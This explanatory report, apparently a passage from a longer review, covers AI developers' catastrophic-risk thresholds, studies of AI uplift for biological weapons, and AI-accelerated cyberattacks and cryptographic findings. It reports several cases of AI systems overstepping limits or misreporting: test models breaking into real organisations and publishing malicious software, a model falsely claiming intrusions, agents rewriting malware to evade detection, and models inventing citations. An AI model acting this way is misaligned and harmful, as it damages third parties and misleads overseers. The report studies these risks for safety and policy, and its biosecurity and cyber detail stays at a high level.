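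The revision requires less damage for CB-2 but more from the model, so CB-2 is now easier to reach in some cases and harder in others. Going by the wording alone, four hypothetical models would be classified as follows.

| What the model can do | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help an expert-backed team use an existing agent, with effects far worse than COVID-19 | Reaches CB-2 | Does not, if no new development is needed |
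| Replace a rare specialist in developing a new agent about as harmful as COVID-19 | Does not | Reaches CB-2 |
| Speed up a rare specialist's work on a new agent far worse than COVID-19, without being able to replace the specialist | Reaches CB-2 | Does not |
| Replace a rare specialist in developing a new agent far worse than COVID-19 | Reaches CB-2 | Reaches CB-2 |

In CB-2, Anthropic now uses "novel" to describe the work of developing a weapon more than the damage it does. This is an improvement, because a known weapon may do as much damage as a new one. It also brings Anthropic's use of the word closer to the idea of a novel mechanism. However, CB-2 only requires a discovery that a leading human specialist could make, not a weapon beyond human invention such as the self-copying machines in *AGI Ruin*.

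A calculation with invented numbers shows why replacing specialists could matter. Suppose 300 people in the world have the necessary expertise, and one in 10,000 of them would be willing to help with a mass killing. The chance that at least one is willing is about 3%. If a model gives the same ability to 30,000 people who are equally likely to be willing, the chance rises to about 95%, even though nobody has become more skilled than today's best specialists.

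OpenAI and Anthropic also set their upper thresholds at different levels. A model that helps an expert develop a new pathogen, but cannot replace the expert, could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold but not Anthropic's CB-2. The consequences of reaching each threshold differ too. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger safeguards, which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but does not promise to meet that standard alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy was stricter and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on,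 the least careful would set the pace of development.

Another Anthropic threshold comes closer to addressing unknown inventions. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The threshold could apply even if nobody had identified the resulting weapon in advance. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, which it considers easier to assess and likely to speed up all the other dangers.

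### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now require companies to manage such risks. SB 53 calls them "catastrophic" and the Code calls them "systemic." OpenAI uses a single definition to comply with both. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The wording is OpenAI's own and may not match either law.

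This definition does not require a new method of harm. Terrorists have killed more than 50 people in one attack with guns and explosives, so reaching the threshold should not take a new kind of weapon. The categories of risk are familiar too. Weapons and cyberattacks count if AI significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the harm they can do. Manipulation includes election interference, and loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Novelty matters only at the next stage, when OpenAI uses its tiers to judge how dangerous a model is.

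The word "catastrophic" can therefore refer to very different amounts of harm. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and covers the legal definitions in separate documents. A company could report a catastrophic risk under a definition like OpenAI's without expecting anything close to a pandemic. The single-incident limit also matters, because the harms Kasirzadeh describes accumulate slowly and might never include one incident large enough to count.

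### The space between the thresholds

A model can be far more dangerous than CB-1 requires and still fall short of CB-2. Critics of such sharp lines argue that many real decisions concern models in this range, and that the available evidence makes it too easy to conclude that a model has not crossed the upper line. No developer can ethically test whether its model could take a new biological weapon from design to use, so developers test parts of the work, such as knowledge, planning and how much the model helps experts. They need evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the line, but even when everyone involved is honest, one missing or uncertain step can be enough to conclude that it has not.

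OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem. Some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. As a precaution, the company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not show otherwise. Anthropic similarly activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 while still unsure whether they were necessary. It later added protections against novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. So a biased verdict need not lead to weak safeguards. But the companies took these precautions at their own discretion, and a company under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

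One proposal is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add intermediate warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much time a model saves in a trial or how often people have to correct it. Suppose experts need 20 days for a harmless task that resembles one difficult step in weapons work. The developer could commit in advance to adding safeguards if a model cut the time to ten days. If experts using the model finished in eight, the developer would have to add the safeguards or explain publicly why not, even if the model couldn't help with the other steps. Partial evidence would then count in favour of caution, and outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its commitment.

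Choosing the right steps and numbers is difficult. Halving the time for one step hardly matters if another step is the real obstacle, and experts may disagree about which one is. Much of the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines and medicines, so setting the levels too low would hinder useful research. Each new level would also have its own grey area, although a mistake about a small increase in safeguards would matter less than a mistake about CB-2.

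Anthropic has already tried something similar outside biology. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The July policy also says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated research, but it lists none between CB-1 and CB-2.

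## Biological weapons, known and new

AI could make biological weapons more dangerous in two ways. It might enable people with little training to make a known weapon, or enable experts to make a worse one than anyone has made. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes the change for experts as raising the ceiling. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds follow the same division, and its February 2026 *Risk Report* gives the company's reasons.

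Individuals and small groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, and a known biological weapon could greatly increase the number of victims. For now, an attempt at a new weapon would more likely come from a better-funded programme with expert staff. A novice would need an AI to serve as something like a tutor, while a weapons programme would want it to do the work of a team of world-class scientists, proposing ideas and improving designs.

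Pandemics have been among the worst catastrophes in history, so a known pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. An engineered pathogen might do far more harm than COVID-19 did. But nobody can know much about a weapon that does not exist, and in February Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to someone developing such a weapon.

A novel weapon would also require three unlikely events. A well-resourced group would have to start work in violation of international agreements, the work would have to succeed, and someone would have to release the result, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. If each step had a 10% chance, the sequence would have a one in 1,000 chance. An AI that doubled the group's chance of success would double the chance of the whole sequence. If the prospect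 of success also made groups twice as likely to try, the chance would quadruple.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Individuals or small groups with modest resources | Better-funded programmes with expert staff |
| What AI might do | Raise novices to the level of experts | Contribute like a team of world-class experts |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic | Far beyond COVID-19 |
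| Anthropic's rating of the risk, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic therefore gave the higher rating to the kind of attack it considered highly unlikely. The greater potential harm probably explains part of this, and the difference in safeguards may explain some of the rest. Anthropic's strongest models already had filters that blocked dangerous questions about known weapons, while for novel weapons the company relied on monitoring its models' capabilities.

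GovAI points out that AI agents can increasingly carry out biological design work on their own, which lets a wider range of people use specialised tools. If this continues, small groups may eventually be able to attempt new biological weapons as well as known ones.

### Plans on paper

Anthropic tested how much its models help people plan to acquire known biological weapons. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan. A control group had only the internet, while others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. But everyone in the Opus 4 group made critical errors, which suggests that none of their plans would have worked as written.

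Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 times the control group's score, or about 70%. Opus 4 fell short at 2.53 times, but the gap was smaller than the margin of error on its score, which was 13 percentage points. The ratio also depends on how well the control group happened to do. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same plans would have crossed the threshold.

A plan can score well and still fail because it gets one essential feature wrong. Reflection, a developer of open AI models, describes a similar exercise in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), with a rubric of 14 features that a plan would need to succeed in a laboratory. If a planner gets each feature right 80% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 80%, but only about 4% of its plans get all 14 right. If it improves to 95% on each feature, its average score rises by only 15 points,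 while the share of plans with no errors rises to 49%. The average score can therefore make a weak model look more dangerous than it is, and can later hide a sharp increase in danger.

Reflection ran a small trial to test whether its Beam model would help novices more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial cannot establish this. One result was an extreme outlier, and a small sample can easily miss help that exists. A comparison between two models also cannot show how much either helps beyond what the internet already offers.

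AI has had large effects on novices' performance in other computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) involved 57 biology novices. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. They worked through eight sets of questions and tasks. According to the review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

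### From the plan to the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But nobody knew whether a novice with such a model could do the laboratory work, as the experts could.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety filters. The participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the production of a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures, and had to work out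 for themselves which materials to use.

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There was no sign that AI helped novices finish the work, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate more than half the time.

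AI made more difference to partial progress. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. It also succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, and the range includes no benefit. Even its upper end is well below the fourfold improvement on computer-based tasks, although the two figures measure different things.

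One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for other causes in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They read the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and approach, which they could do at a computer, and then carry out the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, so lack of manual skill looked like the main problem.

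But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right approach in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The AI models had often given wrong advice, but models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and done the manual work as well as those who did choose correctly, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. It also covers only one task in the sequence. Still, better advice alone could make a considerable difference.

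### How much of a barrier practical skill is

Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues at SecureBio think people put too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), they point out that someone can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills, which a great many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

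However, most of those graduates had teachers. Nearly all the novices in the laboratory trial, who had none, failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. The argument is therefore more convincing for people with some training than for beginners. That is still worrying, because people with some training greatly outnumber the experts who could make a biological weapon today.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite, among others, a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome a lack of experience, but not how many others tried and failed. Making explosives also differs from working with living things, which can die or change during the work.

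Automation could make the user's own skill less important. At AutoDNA, a laboratory built by scientists in Shanghai, AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and coordinate the machines that perform it. The person making the request does not have to supply the human expertise the system depends on. However, Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still had to build the laboratory, stock it and deal with some breakdowns, and that the demonstrations did not involve living cells.

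Novice trials are also relevant to a misaligned AI, which would need people to do the physical work until automated laboratories could do all of it. The trial of 153 novices measured how well AI can guide unskilled people, but it did not test whether people would follow an AI's instructions without knowing their purpose.

Results from such trials go out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, when newer models were already in use. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the organisers, recommends running new trials about every six months and starting to design trials with expert participants, which will be harder to run. Some critics think the focus on novices is a mistake, because experts are closer to being able to cause a catastrophe and may need less help.

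The risk also depends on whether safeguards work. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an article on a technology blog, links the change to a failure in the company's filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters for biological weapons did not cover about 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The higher rating therefore did not require a more capable model or a new kind of weapon.

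### Judging whether AI can help make a new weapon

Much of the evidence on new weapons comes from expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful the help was.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a written test of creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. It was less impressive in two days of conversations about designing biological weapons. The red-teamers found it useful for summarising research and producing many ideas quickly, but it did not consistently offer ideas that went beyond the published literature. It was also overconfident, agreed with users too readily, invented citations and had trouble telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic concluded in February that the model could not yet give substantial help with a novel weapon.

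Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that it had reached CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant diseases, but two of the other three teams did better than all of them. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

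Six teams are too few to settle the question. By chance alone, teams without a specialist would have taken the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic held a similar exercise with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better. But the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist received the highest score for innovation. The exercises suggest that AI can close much of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist, at least on paper. Neither exercise included teams without AI, so they could not measure how wide the gap is without it.

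In a more direct trial, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to develop catastrophic scenarios. Team members without the relevant expertise reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams chose the same general type of agent, which does not suggest much originality.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgement was poor. It sometimes detected a flaw in a plan but went ahead anyway, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project. Still, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team's work on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. It therefore restricted advanced biology in Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, and planned to offer the full abilities only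 to vetted users.

Mythos 5.1 was only modestly more capable. Red-teamers rated its help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant saving an expert meaningful time and 4 meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating from biologists was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. Two of the three chemists rated it as highly as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. The model lacked new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It also sometimes misreported published findings and made plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 and kept the extra safeguards.

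Independent reviewers of the public evidence agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.1 but criticised how Anthropic reached it. The decision relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. This is a weakness because three chemists can rate the same model 3, 3 and 0, so a different choice of experts might have led to a different result.

The reviewers also noted that Anthropic had let outsiders examine the model for other dangers but had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological ones. They suspected that one automated test, in which models and human specialists designed genetic sequences, understated what the model could do. They estimated that the specialists had two to ten times as many resources, and a model with more resources might have done better.

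On this evidence, AI contributes most directly by making existing knowledge easier to use, which mainly helps people who want a known weapon. The models are weakest at producing new ideas. But human experts can supply their own ideas and judgement, and an AI that makes the rest of their work much faster could help them develop a new weapon sooner, even if it invents nothing itself.

### What users have tried to do

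Tests of a model's abilities don't measure what people try to do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models for research that could also support biological weapons. In all five cases, the scientists had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude. Anthropic withheld their names and institutions, and did not assert that any of them intended harm.

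| Research | Known or new agent | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Altered form of a known virus | Filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit related research |
| Adapting an animal virus to mammals | Altered form of a known virus | Mostly clerical, because filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how a family of viruses evades immunity | Known viruses | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
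| Designing molecules based on venoms, with painkillers as one aim | New molecules | Largely unrestricted |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mainly new versions of known toxins | Largely unrestricted, including progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague |

Most of these cases fall between known and novel weapons. Viruses and toxins are familiar dangers, but making an altered virus or redesigned toxin for the first time would require a new discovery. Only the study of immune evasion dealt solely with existing viruses, and its application proposed removing a gene to confirm that this made a virus less harmful. The newest agents were not necessarily the most dangerous. A known virus might cause a much larger catastrophe than the venoms and toxins, which could not spread from person to person.

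Anthropic's filters worked best on the kinds of research they were designed to block. They are meant to keep novices from making known weapons, so they let the work on venoms and toxins through. Stricter filters would also have obstructed research into medicines, because the same request can come from someone developing a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only if it checks who the users are.

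In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. His description goes further than the published evidence, which shows research with possible military uses but does not establish that anyone was building a weapon.

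The users were trained scientists and fit Anthropic's description of people who might develop novel weapons better than its description of novices. But Anthropic chose the cases as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Defences designed for known threats

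A new agent could be harder to stop because many defences work by recognising known threats. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can compare each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and investigate any match. A 2025 study in Science found that screening software could miss harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After updates, the software detected most of these proteins, but not all.

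AI developers now test whether their models could help someone get past this screening. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that a passing score shows a design would work biologically. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other AI agents have done better than the median human expert on similar tasks. These results are a reason to improve screening, but they do not show that anyone could turn the designs into a weapon.

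Medical defences also depend on prior knowledge. Governments can stockpile vaccines and treatments for a known disease, and laboratories can prepare tests for it. If the disease is new, doctors may first mistake it for something else, and scientists have to identify it before they can develop a test or vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, but if cases of a disease doubled every week, a delay of only ten weeks would multiply them about a thousandfold.

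Known diseases can still be hard to defend against. One of the viruses in Anthropic's misuse cases has no licensed treatment, and even a good vaccine helps little if there are too few doses. An altered virus, meanwhile, may be similar enough to the original for existing vaccines and tests to work. Preparedness can therefore matter more than whether the agent is new.

An attacker who develops a new weapon has to test it, which takes time and risks exposure. One who uses a known agent faces better-prepared defenders but can learn from what others have done. A small group may therefore value reliability over surprise, while a state programme has more resources to make a new weapon reliable.

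Some defences work even if nobody has recognised the threat. Good ventilation and protective masks can reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, and laboratories can search wastewater for unusual genetic material. But Anthropic finds it hard to see how AI could help defenders against biological weapons as much as it helps attackers. It thinks defenders have better prospects of using AI to protect themselves in cybersecurity.

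## Cyberattacks through known and undiscovered flaws

Defenders may do better in cybersecurity than in biology because they can remove the weakness that an attacker relies on. Nobody can quickly make everyone immune to a new disease, but a programmer can fix a software flaw and send the fix to every computer that runs the software. But the fix only works once somebody installs it, and attackers exploit the flaw in the meantime.

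### The life of a software flaw

A flaw usually starts as an ordinary programming mistake and may go unnoticed for years. A security researcher who finds one normally tells the software's maintainers privately so they can write a fix, called a patch, before anyone else learns of the flaw. A criminal or spy who finds one uses it and tells nobody. A flaw the maintainers don't yet know about is called a zero-day, and users have no patch to install for it.

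Releasing a patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw and exploit it on computers that haven't been updated. Suppose a million computers have the flaw, and each week their owners update 10% of those still exposed. After ten weeks about 350,000 are still exposed, and after a year about 4,000. An attacker who needs four weeks to turn the patch into a working attack will find about 656,000 exposed computers, while one who needs a day will find about 985,000.

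AI can speed up most of these stages. According to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them is becoming cheaper, faster and less dependent on scarce experts. Defenders benefit too. Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in the Firefox web browser, which Mozilla then patched.

People are finding software flaws faster than they are repairing them. Clubic (2026) reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has hardly changed, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

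Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by VulnCheck, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers but not yet fixed. Some of these may be harmless, and reporting them privately does not reveal them to criminals. But if one company's AI can find a flaw, a similar AI used by someone else probably can too.

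Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), but word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites rather than risk an attack. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders found the flaws first, and the episode might have gone very differently if criminals had.

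### What attackers achieve with familiar methods

Most attackers do not need a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes cyberattacks that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated much of the work. The attackers relied mainly on phishing (messages that trick people into giving away access), stolen passwords and digital keys, and unpatched machines.

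| Attackers | Main way in | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to Russia | Phishing | Mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office |
| The same group | Stolen passwords | More than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Keys left inside phone apps and code libraries | Access to many companies, after searching 1.8 million apps |
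| One of the same criminals | A common type of website flaw | Data from thousands of a software provider's customers |

Spies and thieves used all of these methods before AI, but AI lets them work faster and does some of the labour for them. One group went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud computers in about three hours. AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The spies linked to Russia had agents check whether security products recognised their malicious software, and rewrite it until the products no longer did. Defenders used to make attackers start again by learning to recognise their tools, but starting again now takes much less work.

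Like the biological cases from the same publication, these are not typical. The attackers also had to supervise the AI to some extent, and people still chose the targets. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* describes an earlier criminal campaign in which the model sometimes falsely reported entering systems. However, none of the attackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

Some of the best evidence about stronger models comes from accidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during these tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. They used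 basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and opening pages that required no login. In one case a model published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real computers, including one owned by a security company, ran it within about an hour.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four, a single copy of a model had worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time, without trying to hide its actions. Even so, the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusion. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

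Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that who gets hacked still depends on precautions that have mattered for three decades. The incidents mostly support him, since stronger passwords would have stopped some of the break-ins. They also show that many organisations still haven't taken those precautions.

These successes are weaker evidence about well-defended targets. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 systems before it broke into one. A thief can rob whichever company is least protected, but someone who wants to black out a country has to get into particular systems. OpenAI's Fouad Matin made a similar point in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. He expected a defended organisation to catch "pretty easily" an attack that depends on a model trying for a long time. His claim is less reassuring now that OpenAI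 has rated one of its models Critical for cybersecurity and there are reports of AI agents rewriting malicious software to avoid detection, though it may still be true of the best-defended organisations.

### Why an undiscovered flaw could be worse

OpenAI considers new kinds of cyber operation generally the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Its examples are attacks that use new zero-days, for which no patch exists yet, or new ways of controlling computers after a break-in. Security software often works by recognising known attacks, so it may miss these.

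The scarcity of zero-days also limits the danger. Using one risks revealing it, so an attacker who has only one will save it for a valuable target. If AI made zero-days plentiful, attackers could use them freely, and an operation that once required a state's resources might become routine. Each new flaw would then be less surprising, but defenders would have many more to deal with.

Finding a zero-day, a flaw that defenders don't yet know about, is a discovery, but attacking through one is not a novel mechanism as self-copying nanomachines would be. A new zero-day is more like a new molecule in a known class of poisons. People have found and used zero-days for decades, and maintainers learn of new flaws every day. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, used four zero-days and probably wrecked about a thousand machines at an Iranian uranium plant. Many experts regard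 it as the first cyberweapon to destroy industrial equipment, and its makers did need zero-days.

The greatest danger of an undiscovered flaw is that many systems may share it. Suppose an attacker using ordinary methods has a 5% chance of getting into each of 100 electricity companies, independently of the others. On average the attacker will get into five, and the chance of getting into half or more is practically zero. If instead all 100 use the same software, and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that gives access to all of them, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance of getting into all 100 at once.

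But many systems can share a known flaw too. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017, relied partly on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about three months earlier. It first got in through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it used stolen passwords to reach computers that had the patch. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept the Windows flaw secret before someone leaked the agency's method of exploiting it, but the flaw caused the most damage after it was no longer a zero-day.

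### The cryptographic findings

The best recent candidate for a discovery that could weaken many systems at once is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists some of the systems that depend on it, from bank logins and Wi-Fi networks to cars and a city's electrical grid. Unlike a mistake in one program, which affects only that program's users, a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that relies on it, however carefully written.

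Two sets of findings came out within a few days of each other, and many people confused them. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice problems, which underlie the main "post-quantum" standards. Governments want to move to these standards because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of the cryptography now in use. One paper describes a new quantum attack on some lattice systems. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of such systems.

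CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, says that the attack matters mainly because of how its work grows as the system gets bigger. A lattice system is built from mathematical blocks of size n. For an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps. The work for the new attack grows roughly like n raised to the power log₂ n, so the same doubling raises it only from about 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

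Those figures leave out constants and the number of blocks, which make the attack infeasible in practice. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the current standards. The older attacks need less computation but are also infeasible. Stronger versions of the standards add more blocks rather than larger ones, so the attack's main advantage does not directly apply. Still, CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

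The other findings are more worrying, and the public knows much less about them. On December 2, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to reporters that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed.

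US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat" but want a faster move to the post-quantum standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI state that the weaknesses do not affect those standards. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets them, assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remains confident in the standards. However, many organisations have not yet adopted them.

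Nobody has officially named the weakened systems. Cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the wording of the government's guidance that they are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites and apps use (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). The guidance asks operators to find those systems but allows larger curves and RSA, an older method, as stopgaps. Matishak and Martin caution that the guidance does not call any of these systems broken, and that the US government had not approved the listed methods for its most sensitive networks. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the matter and advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

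The harm such a discovery could do depends on how much it costs to use and which keys the attacker chooses. Valsorda reads the official wording as a hint that an attack is barely practical and very expensive. If breaking one key cost $1 million, for instance, an attacker with $100 million could break only a hundred, far too few to attack every website in the world. But a software company may use one key to prove that its updates are genuine, and an attacker who could forge that proof might reach millions of computers.

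The remedy is further along than usual because cryptographers had already developed replacements in preparation for quantum computers. Installing them will take longer. A US executive order from June gives government agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish, while Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. New cryptography won't protect secrets that someone has already intercepted, and spies are storing encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later.

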